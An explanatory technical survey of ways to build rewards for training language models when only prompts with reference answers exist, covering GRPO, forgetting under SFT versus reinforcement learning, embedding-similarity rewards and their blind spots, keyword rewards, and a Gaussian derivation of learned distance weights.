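# Reward models for language models learned from example answers and embedding distances

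## Why a reward must be built when only example answers exist

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities using a reward, a number that grades a whole output. A reward model is a function that computes this number, usually a neural network trained on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers often have only a collection of prompts with a good answer to each, without such judgements or an automatic way to check an output. Since 2025 researchers have proposed several ways to turn such a collection into a reward.

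Researchers call the model being trained the policy, since it acts as a rule for producing outputs from prompts. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training. The reference answer is the good answer that the dataset pairs with a prompt.

### From imitation to reward

The obvious use of reference answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Write x for a prompt, g for its reference answer and π for the policy. SFT minimises

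L = −Σₜ log π(gₜ | x, g₁ … gₜ₋₁),

which adds up, token by token, how improbable the policy finds the reference answer. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, place SFT in an older family, behaviour cloning, which goes back to a 1988 system that learned to drive by copying human drivers.

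In policy-gradient training, the policy π samples an output y for a prompt x, a reward function scores it as r(x, y), and the update moves the model's parameters along r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x). The update in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is ∇log π(g | x), where g is the example answer. Policy-gradient training therefore replaces the example answer with the model's own output, and the constant weight of 1 with the reward.

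Most systems also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the full objective as the average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The best policy under this objective is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β makes the reward count more. One extra point of reward, even if given by mistake, multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

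Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm behind much of the recent work. For each prompt it samples a group of rollouts and converts their rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

An update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. For example, four rollouts with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

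If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). The rewards then produce no update, even if one of the wrong answers was nearly right, and only the KL penalty can still move the policy.

The division also magnifies small differences in reward, which matters when the reward is an estimate. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 yield practically the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so if the 0.01 gap is noise, GRPO still makes a full-sized update based on it.

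### Having the answer and having a checker

Rewards usually come from human comparisons or from a verifier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit the reward r so that the probability of one output beating another equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. An output that scores one point higher than another therefore has about a 73% chance of being preferred. A verifier is a program or model that checks the output, and training on its results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Zeng and colleagues cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers ran programming answers against test cases. One reproduction of that work gave 2 points for a matching final answer, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 for an answer that the program could not read. A reward from an exact check of this kind is called a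 ground-truth reward.

A translation agency might have an archive of approved translations but no rankings of rival drafts. It then has no preferences to fit, and no program can decide whether a new translation is right. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. Only the reward is unknown. They list helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality among the properties that are hard to write down as a reward.

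The agency's dataset gives one good answer, g, for each prompt x, but no value of r(x, y) for any other text y. Exact matching, the crudest way to score texts, assigns 1 to a verbatim copy of g and 0 to everything else. On long answers, almost every group would then score 0, 0, 0, 0, which leaves GRPO with no signal for updating the model. The examples also don't determine the reward by themselves, since a function that gives every text the same score is consistent with g being a best answer. Anyone who builds a reward from such data has to assume something about which departures from g matter.

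A mathematics dataset can have the same format as a dataset of translations, letters or prose proofs, with a prompt and an example answer in each row. When the mathematics answer is a number, there is a simple and reliable way to check a response: extract its final number and compare it with the example's. Translations, letters and prose proofs have no equivalent check, so a reward must be built for them.

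In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) ask the general question of whether one can learn a reward from good data alone and then train on it more effectively than by maximising likelihood. Their experiments cover tabular classification and model-based reinforcement learning, so they provide little direct evidence about language models.

### What reinforcement learning could add to SFT

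SFT needs no reward, so building one requires a justification. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers commonly run SFT first and then reinforcement learning, provided that they can train a reliable reward model. Three arguments support adding the reinforcement learning stage.

One reason to build a reward is that token likelihood does not always match the quality of the whole text. Suppose the reference answer is "The meeting is on Tuesday at nine." The sentence "The meeting is at nine on Tuesday" is just as good, yet SFT works against it, because raising the probability of "on" after "is" takes probability from "at". Replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" ruins the answer, though it changes only one token. Benechehab and colleagues point to BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores for comparing a generated text with a reference, which do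 not break down into token-by-token likelihoods. A policy gradient can optimise any score of the whole sequence, but this helps only as far as the score reflects the quality of the text.

Errors can also accumulate. During SFT the policy always continues a prefix from the reference answer, but in use it continues its own text. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the output away from the kind of text seen in training, only about 13% of 200-token outputs never leave it, and SFT includes no examples of how to recover. Zeng and colleagues cite a classic result in which the performance lost through imitation grows with the square of the output's length. They also report a newer analysis whose guarantees do not worsen with length, but it requires training to minimise the SFT loss exactly, which is not achievable with neural networks. The newer analysis therefore weakens the argument about accumulating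 errors but does not refute it.

### Does on-policy training forget less?

Most of the recent debate has been about forgetting, where a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. Training is on-policy when the model learns from texts generated by its current version, as in GRPO, and off-policy when the texts come from elsewhere, as in SFT on a fixed dataset.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared SFT with GRPO (for the robot, REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method). The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each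 method reached between learning the new skill and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, the old abilities stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved. With SFT, they declined substantially, most sharply in mathematics.

They explain the difference in forgetting by KL divergence. In a toy problem, a small network had to label a digit as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.71 for the language models. SFT on labels chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that forgetting depends more on the target a model is trained toward than on the training algorithm.

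Sampling from the policy keeps the training target close to the current policy. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer probability 0.6 and two right answers 0.3 and 0.1. Keeping only the correct samples raises the right answers to 0.75 and 0.25. Of all distributions that give only right answers, this one is closest to the old policy, with KL(new ‖ old) = 0.92. If the reference answer is the rarer of the two, SFT pushes the policy towards that answer alone, at a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for 0/1 rewards, under conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet.

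*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with larger models. The paper's SFT data came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Gain is the improvement on the target task, and drop is the average decline on other tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
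| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama on instruction following, so Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to the on-policy data. SFT also caused little forgetting when the training data were correct answers that the policy generated anew at the start of each epoch. They add that KL divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments.

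The most serious challenge came a year later from Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), whose *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* argues that much of the reported damage comes from the training settings. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced SFT's score on the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of old ability. They also reran the general-knowledge case in the table, the worst one for SFT, and found settings at which SFT matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, on answers written by the model itself, and found that it reduced forgetting but never reached the same performance. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the later one depends on a search for settings that protect old abilities as well as build the new one.

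Joshi and colleagues mostly compare SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method that needs no reward. A copy of the model gets the reference answer in its prompt, and the policy learns to match that copy's token probabilities on the policy's own rollouts. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings than SFT, but it also caused forgetting when tuned only for the new task.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget earlier tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in a row. Under GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. Under SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The source of the reference answers also seems to matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a Qwen model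 harmed a Gemma model far more than it harmed another Qwen model. On one hard science benchmark, the fine-tuned Qwen beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT under ordinary settings, and that careful tuning of SFT closes much of the gap. Reducing forgetting is therefore a weak reason, on its own, to build a reward. Both 2025 studies also used a ground-truth reward for reinforcement learning. If on-policy sampling is what reduces forgetting, a reward built from reference answers should help too, but neither study tested one.

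### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Many of these rewards rely on an embedding, a vector that a neural network assigns to a text. Texts with similar meanings are meant to get nearby vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

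Suppose the reference answer has the vector (2, 1, 2) and two rollouts have the vectors (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, −2). All three vectors have length 3, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 9. The first rollout's dot product with the reference is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which gives a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89. The second's is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, which gives a similarity of 0. If every vector is scaled to length 1, distance is equivalent to cosine similarity, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

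A graded score of this kind lets GRPO resume learning when every rollout fails an exact match. Four such rollouts might have similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 to the reference answer. Their advantages are then +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the policy shifts towards the rollout closest to the reference. Whether that rollout is also the best one depends on what the embedding captures.

Researchers have built rewards from reference answers in these ways:

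- by scoring a rollout's similarity to the reference answer with a fixed embedding model;
- by learning from the data how much each direction of the embedding should count in the distance;
- by matching the average features of the policy's outputs to those of the reference answers;
- by training a scorer on labelled examples or on demonstrations, which includes inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from good behaviour;
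- by training a judge alongside the policy to tell its outputs from reference answers;
- by using the probability that a model assigns to the reference answer.

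## Rewarding similarity to a reference answer with a fixed embedding model

A developer needs only reference answers and an off-the-shelf embedding model to compute a reward. The developer freezes the embedding model's parameters throughout training. The reward s for an output y is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of y and the reference answer g.

The vector for g never changes, so scoring a rollout takes one pass through the embedding model, which is often much smaller than the policy. Developers then train on the score with GRPO or with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO is based on. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward for each prompt, then compares the actual reward with that prediction.

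Training on this reward means assuming that a text closer to the reference answer in the embedding space is a better text.

### Shaping the cosine

Texts on the same subject tend to have high cosines whether or not they agree, so several researchers reshape the score before training on it. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, sets negative cosines to zero and raises the rest to a power:

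r = max(0, s)^α, with α ≥ 1.

At α = 4, a cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.66 and a cosine of 0.6 gives 0.13. The first rollout's reward is five times the second's, although its raw cosine is only 1.5 times as high.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, use a threshold τ. A rollout with s ≤ τ gets nothing, and any other rollout gets

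r = (s − τ) / (1 − τ).

With τ = 0.6, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.75, a cosine of 0.7 becomes 0.25, and any cosine at or below 0.6 becomes 0. They set τ to the similarity that the policy reaches before reinforcement learning, so the policy is rewarded only for improving on it.

A third way to shape the reward is to subtract a baseline. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) average the embeddings of texts from their dataset into a vector m and set the reward to r = 4 · [cos(y, g) − cos(y, m)], where y is the embedding of the rollout and g is the embedding of the reference. A rollout with a cosine of 0.85 to its reference and 0.65 to the average gets a reward of 0.8. The subtraction lowers the reward for text that merely sounds like an explanation.

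GRPO partly undoes this, because its advantages don't change when every reward in a group is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose the policy gives four wrong answers, with cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to the reference. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.112, which gives the advantages in the second row below.

| Reward | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
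|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Cosine to the power 4 | +1.50 | +0.26 | −0.60 | −1.15 |
| Threshold at 0.75, then rescaled | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

Unlike exact match, the cosine gives the policy an update here, but that update makes a wrong answer more likely. This helps only if right answers lie further in the same direction. The update would be just as large for cosines of 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76, even if the differences came from punctuation. The power shifts some weight towards the best rollout, and the threshold stops GRPO from ranking rollouts that score below it. Dividing by 1 − τ has no effect under GRPO unless the developer adds other rewards to the similarity score.

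### A graded score against an exact match

Plashchinsky tested the cosine reward where exact matches were rare. The policy was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with either 124 million or 774 million parameters. A much stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote one reference answer per prompt. The five tasks were naming the colour that two others make, giving an antonym, naming a word's category, copying a string, and rewriting a cheerful sentence as a gloomy one. Each run used PPO for 100,000 episodes of one output each. The comparison runs used the same settings but gave a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise.

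The 0/1 reward stayed at or near zero on all five tasks, so the policies trained on it learned almost nothing. The similarity reward rose to about 0.7–0.8 for antonyms, 0.6–0.8 for copying and 0.35–0.5 for categories. On the gloomy rewrites it jumped to about 0.4 and stopped there, while the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell almost to zero.

These curves show that PPO can increase the cosine reward. They are weaker evidence of correctness, because Plashchinsky tracked each run by its own reward, and a similarity reward of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the antonyms were right. The antonym and rewriting tasks are also awkward to score with an embedding, because the right output means the opposite of a word or sentence in the prompt but shares its topic.

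*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a cosine reward with an exact-match reward on a common scale. The paper uses fast-weight models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. The policy continues a passage for a few tokens, and the passage's real continuation serves as the reference. The cosine reward is the average, over positions, of the cosine similarity between the policy's final-layer vectors for the sampled and real tokens. It is closely related to the frozen-embedder reward, but its embeddings come from the policy. The exact-match reward is the fraction of positions at which the sampled token equals the real one.

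The scores below are averages over 12 long-document tasks from the LongBench benchmark.

| Training | LaCT, 760 million parameters | DeltaNet, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, both rewards added | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, cosine | 16.9 | 17.0 |

The cosine beat exact match by 0.3 and 0.5 points. For LaCT, exact match alone achieved 3.1 of the 3.4 points gained over SFT, so the similarity measure accounts for little of the improvement. One likely reason is that this exact-match reward gives partial credit, so a five-token continuation with three correct tokens scores 0.6. Plashchinsky's 0/1 reward gave no partial credit, and the contrast between the two studies suggests that much of the benefit of a cosine comes from having a graded score.

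Hwang and colleagues also found that the cosine reward worked best on short continuations. Average scores rose as continuations grew to five tokens and fell at seven, and they suspect the reward becomes less sharp over longer ones. When they trained a model on a prompt just before it answered, they switched to exact match, because memorising the text mattered more than capturing its gist.

### Comparisons with SFT

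In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) ran the largest test of the plain cosine. They sampled 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, TULU and INFINITY, and trained the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 32B with eight rollouts per prompt. They tested two embedding models. MiniLM has 33 million parameters and processes only the first 512 tokens of a text, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B has 8 billion parameters and processes the whole output. A rollout lost a point if it repeated a passage longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference answer, though training stayed stable without this penalty.

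On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, Qwen 7B won 26.34% of comparisons when trained on INFINITY with the MiniLM reward and 21.01% when trained on it with SFT. Running SFT first and then the cosine reward raised the win rate to 30.73%. The MiniLM reward beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 other benchmarks, depending on the model and dataset. The lowest count, 9, was for the 32B model trained on INFINITY, and the larger embedder raised it to 12.

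The wins look different next to the scores from before training. These are for Qwen 7B on TULU:

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | Cosine, MiniLM | Cosine, Qwen3 embedder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.2 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.4 | 48.9 | 53.8 | 57.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.7 | 65.2 | 56.7 | 62.8 |

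On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the cosine reward beat SFT mostly because SFT made the model worse. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the same objection applies. Wang and colleagues set the learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning on the Qwen models, and thirty times higher on Llama. Joshi and colleagues showed that gentler settings remove much of SFT's forgetting. On programming, SFT improved the model and the MiniLM reward did not, which is plausible because a program with one wrong operator reads almost the same as a working one.

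Zhang and colleagues applied their thresholded cosine to Tibetan, a language that most models handle badly. They first gave Qwen3-4B a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples so that it could at least write in the right script. They then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, separately on about 90,000 examples of Tibetan–Chinese translation and about 15,000 of Tibetan headline writing. Their embedder was a multilingual model they had first trained on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences.

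A multilingual embedding model gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so an output that mixes Tibetan with Chinese can still score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second reward of 1 if a simple check of the characters found only the intended language, and 0 otherwise. The total reward was this language reward plus 1.5 times the similarity reward.

Reinforcement learning raised the translation model's BLEU score from 0.395 to 0.452 and its average similarity to the references from 0.559 to 0.716. Comparison with SFT on all of the same data is a more demanding test. In the table, the Chinese reading score measures how much of an earlier ability each model kept, and the last column gives the share of head-to-head comparisons each model won, as judged by a language model (the rest were ties).

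| Task and training | Word overlap with reference | Similarity to reference | Chinese reading | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, SFT | 0.601 | 0.828 | 41.8 | 59.2% |
| Translation, cosine reward | 0.452 | 0.716 | 47.0 | 33.5% |
| Headlines, SFT | 0.310 | 0.650 | 44.2 | 35.1% |
| Headlines, cosine reward | 0.253 | 0.640 | 45.1 | 51.2% |

SFT did clearly better on translation, even in similarity to the reference, which the other model was trained to increase. The cosine reward did better on headlines, where many different answers are acceptable and copying one of them is less useful. It also preserved more of the model's Chinese, by 5.2 points after translation training and 0.9 after headline training. But the reinforcement learning run used a learning rate 40 times lower than SFT's and made one pass over the data, while SFT made three. A model that changes less during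 training forgets less but also learns less. The translation results fit that explanation as well as they fit Zhang and colleagues' own, that matching meaning interferes less with old knowledge than matching words.

They also varied the reward for translation. Similarity plus the language check reached 0.716 on the similarity measure, and BLEU plus the language check reached 0.638. BLEU plus similarity, without the check, fell to 0.231 as the model began mixing languages in its output. The comparison between the first two favours the embedding reward, because it scores the models on the kind of similarity that this reward increases.

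### Rewarding explanations

Pappone and colleagues used cosine similarity to reward a model's explanations, which no program could check. Their data came from the Italian entrance examination for medical schools, where each multiple-choice question had a correct option and an explanation by a tutor. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on textbooks, then with SFT, then with 1,000 steps of GRPO with six rollouts per prompt. The reward was an unweighted sum of four parts: the similarity between the model's explanation and the tutor's, a point for the correct option, a point for the required format, and a reward for writing out some reasoning first. The embedding model had 600 million parameters.

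They replaced the similarity part with alternatives and had three language models compare the resulting explanations in pairs. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity plus ROUGE (word overlap) | 1542 |
| ROUGE alone | 1507 |
| Score from a language-model judge | 1481 |
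| No further training (original model) | 1467 |

Similarity's 47-point lead over ROUGE corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The similarity reward also cost less than a judge model and was more consistent between runs. Accuracy on the questions barely differed, at 0.581 with similarity and 0.580 with either ROUGE or the judge. All three versions also received a ground-truth reward for the correct option, so this experiment supports adding cosine similarity to a verifier but provides little evidence of how it would perform alone.

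### Prompts without a reference answer

A cosine reward can also work for prompts that have no reference answer, if the developer has other texts with scores. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model to write Bluesky posts about news articles. They had an archive of real posts and the reactions to each.

They first turned the reactions into a score. A repost counted 9, a reply 4 and a like 1. From the total they subtracted the average for the same user's recent posts, since ten likes mean more for an obscure account than for a famous one. They then rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1. A new post y receives the reward

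r(y) = max over past posts p of [cos(y, p) · w(p)],

where w(p) is the rescaled score of the past post. Suppose y has a cosine of 0.9 to a post with a score of 0.4, and a cosine of 0.5 to the most successful post in the archive, whose score is 1. The products are 0.36 and 0.50, so the reward is 0.50, and it comes from the post that y resembles less. The maximum runs over the whole archive, so that post may concern a different article altogether. The formula therefore pulls the policy towards whatever was popular, and only loosely towards good posts on the subject at hand.

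In one run of 347 steps, the outputs stayed varied for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight rollouts for a prompt were identical, consisting of a headline followed by a link. With every advantage at zero, the reward could no longer move the policy away from this output. Krishnan and Evans added penalties for rollouts that were too similar, but found that too many penalties at once made the model repeat its instructions. They tested their reported gains on six prompts, without a comparison to SFT, and call the results preliminary. The experiment demonstrates a way to carry a reward over from scored examples, but does not yet establish that the method works.

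### Numbers, negation and names

The policy can learn only the distinctions that the embedding makes. Researchers have tested some of these distinctions on fixed pairs of sentences, without reinforcement learning, and found that embeddings do poorly on the details that often decide whether an answer is right.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, built 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other gives the same investor 5%. An embedding model passes if it places the question closer to the correct answer. Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and smaller encoder models averaged 51%.

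Two of the tested models have served as rewards in the studies above. On whole numbers from 1 to 999, MiniLM scored 50.6% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53.7%. Scores depended heavily on the notation, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B reaching about 70% on percentages and 52% on four-digit numbers.

This test is somewhat harder than the reward's task because it compares a question with an answer rather than two answers. A rollout that copies the reference exactly always has a cosine of 1, so the right number wins when the wording is otherwise identical. But rollouts usually differ in wording too. If changing the number barely changes the vector, a rollout with the wrong number can outscore a correct one because its wording is closer to the reference.

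Embedding models can place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated copy and with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters had judged to mean nearly the same as the original. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negated copy closer to the original, and the ninth gave a tie. One model gave the negation a similarity of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. If these were the only two rollouts in a GRPO group and similarity to the original were the reward, the negation would get an advantage of +1 and the paraphrase −1.

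That example is worse than average. Among all pairs that human raters placed in the top fifth of the similarity scale, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the negation was in 77% of cases. In the remaining 23%, a reward would favour the opposite of the reference. For pairs one step down, which raters considered roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time. Negated sentences always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the original.

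To repair this, Cao left the embedding model unchanged and gave more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations, a simple case of learning from data how much each direction should count. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead proposes further training the embedding model on sets of contrasting sentences written by a language model. The training covers hedged statements as well as negated ones, since "may be real" and "is real" also make different claims. Cao points out that such repairs make embeddings less suitable for general use, because many applications depend more on a sentence's topic than on whether it is negated.

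Names cause a similar problem. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) give the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings because both are large American cities. They drew this illustration from reading their data and did not measure how often the problem occurs. The same failure is plausible for any short factual answer, where the name may be the only part that matters.

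### Word overlap as an alternative

In a study by Wang, Brahman and colleagues, a simple count of shared words worked better than embeddings. They show a response to a small language model and ask it to guess the instruction behind the response. The reward is the similarity between the guessed instruction and the real one, not between the response and a reference answer. A response that strays from the request should lead to a wrong guess.

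They prefer to measure similarity by word-level F1, the harmonic mean of the share of guessed words that occur in the real instruction and the share of real words that occur in the guess. For example, the real instruction might be "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the guess "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". Not counting articles, the instruction has six words, the guess has nine, and they share four. The fractions are therefore 4/9 and 4/6, and F1 is 0.53. An embedding would place these two requests close together, although they call for different answers.

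The researchers tested each measure on a benchmark where the reward is used to pick the best of four responses, so chance is 25%. F1 reached 37.4%, and the cosine between embeddings from RoBERTa-Large reached 27.7%. BERTScore, which compares embeddings token by token instead of using a single vector for each text, reached 36.1%. Much of the cosine measure's shortfall therefore seems to come from using one vector per text, and perhaps from the choice of RoBERTa, an older model not trained to compare sentences. The researchers say F1 did best because instructions are short and depend on exact words.

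The order reverses for longer texts in the two studies that made the comparison. Cosine similarity did better than ROUGE on Pappone and colleagues' explanations and better than BLEU on Zhang and colleagues' translations. Ordinary word overlap gives some credit for every shared word, even words unrelated to the content, and it penalises good paraphrases.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps word matching but restricts it to important words. Before training, a language model lists the key points of each reference answer and picks out short keywords for each point, about 15% of the text in total. During training, a program looks for these keywords in the rollout and measures the longest sequence of them that appears in the same order in both texts. If the reference has three keywords for a point and the rollout has two of them in the right order, the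 point scores 2/3. A second part of the reward comes from small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. The language model also writes these programs before training.

They trained Qwen 2.5 base models on 10,000 prompts and averaged the results over five benchmarks of open-ended requests.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| SFT, same 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
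| GRPO, reward model trained on preferences | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO, keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The BLEU reward did worse than SFT on the same prompts, but the keyword reward did better than SFT on ten times as many prompts. Jiang and colleagues did not include an embedding reward, so their table doesn't show whether it would do better or worse than the keyword reward on open-ended answers. Keyword matching detects a changed date or city that cosine similarity may miss, if the language model chose that date or city as a keyword. But it can miss negation, because a sentence that denies the reference's claim can still contain all of its keywords in the right order.

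## Learning the weights of the distance from the data

Cosine similarity between embeddings gives every direction of the embedding space the same weight. Cao changed those weights to handle negation, but needed pairs of paraphrases and negations to choose them. Benechehab and colleagues propose choosing the weights from the reference answers alone.

They set up two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a policy on a given reward. The outer problem is to find the reward whose trained policy gives the dataset the highest likelihood. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. It goes back to a 1934 economic model in which a leader chooses while anticipating a follower's response.

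In principle, a developer could solve the whole problem by trial and error. They would pick some weights, train a policy until it stops improving, record the log-probability it gives to the reference answers, then change the weights and start again.

The outer problem adds a criterion that the examples alone lack. For instance, it rules out a reward that gives every text the same score, because a policy trained on that reward learns nothing about the examples and assigns them a low likelihood.

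### A reward with adjustable weights

Write y for the vector of the reference answer and ŷ for the vector of the policy's output. The reward is

r_U(ŷ, y) = −(ŷ − y)ᵀ U (ŷ − y),

where U is a matrix of weights. Benechehab and colleagues require U to be symmetric and positive definite, which makes the reward zero when ŷ = y and negative everywhere else. If U is the identity matrix, the reward is minus the ordinary squared distance. If U has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, an output that is off by 1 in the first coordinate and by 2 in the second gets −(3·1 + 1·4) = −7.

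The inner problem maximises the average reward plus λ · H, where H is the policy's entropy and λ > 0 sets how much entropy counts. Without the entropy term, the best policy would always produce the highest-scoring output. The KL penalty in the usual objective for language models has a similar effect, because −KL(π ‖ π₀) equals the entropy of π plus the average of log π₀.

To solve both problems exactly, they assume that everything is Gaussian. For an input x, the good answers follow a normal distribution with mean Λx and covariance Σ. The policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean Ax and covariance B, and training adjusts A and B. Under these assumptions exactly one matrix solves the outer problem:

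U* = (λ/2) Σ⁻¹.

### The one-dimensional case

The derivation is short when answers are single numbers. Fix an input. Let its good answers have mean μ and variance σ², let the policy's outputs have mean m and variance v, and let the reward be −u(ŷ − y)², with a single weight u. The policy samples ŷ without seeing y, so the average of (ŷ − y)² is (m − μ)² + v + σ². The entropy of a normal distribution is ½ log(2πev). The inner problem therefore maximises

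J(m, v) = −u[(m − μ)² + v + σ²] + (λ/2) log(2πev).

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives −2u(m − μ) = 0, so m = μ. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives −u + λ/(2v) = 0, so

v = λ/(2u).

The policy thus learns the right mean whatever the weight, and the weight controls only how far its outputs spread around that mean.

The outer problem asks which spread makes the data most likely. With m = μ, the average log-likelihood of a good answer is

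L(v) = −½ log(2πv) − σ²/(2v).

Its derivative is (σ² − v)/(2v²), which is zero when v = σ². The policy should vary exactly as much as the good answers do. Combining v = σ² with v = λ/(2u) gives

u = λ/(2σ²),

which is the general formula for one dimension.

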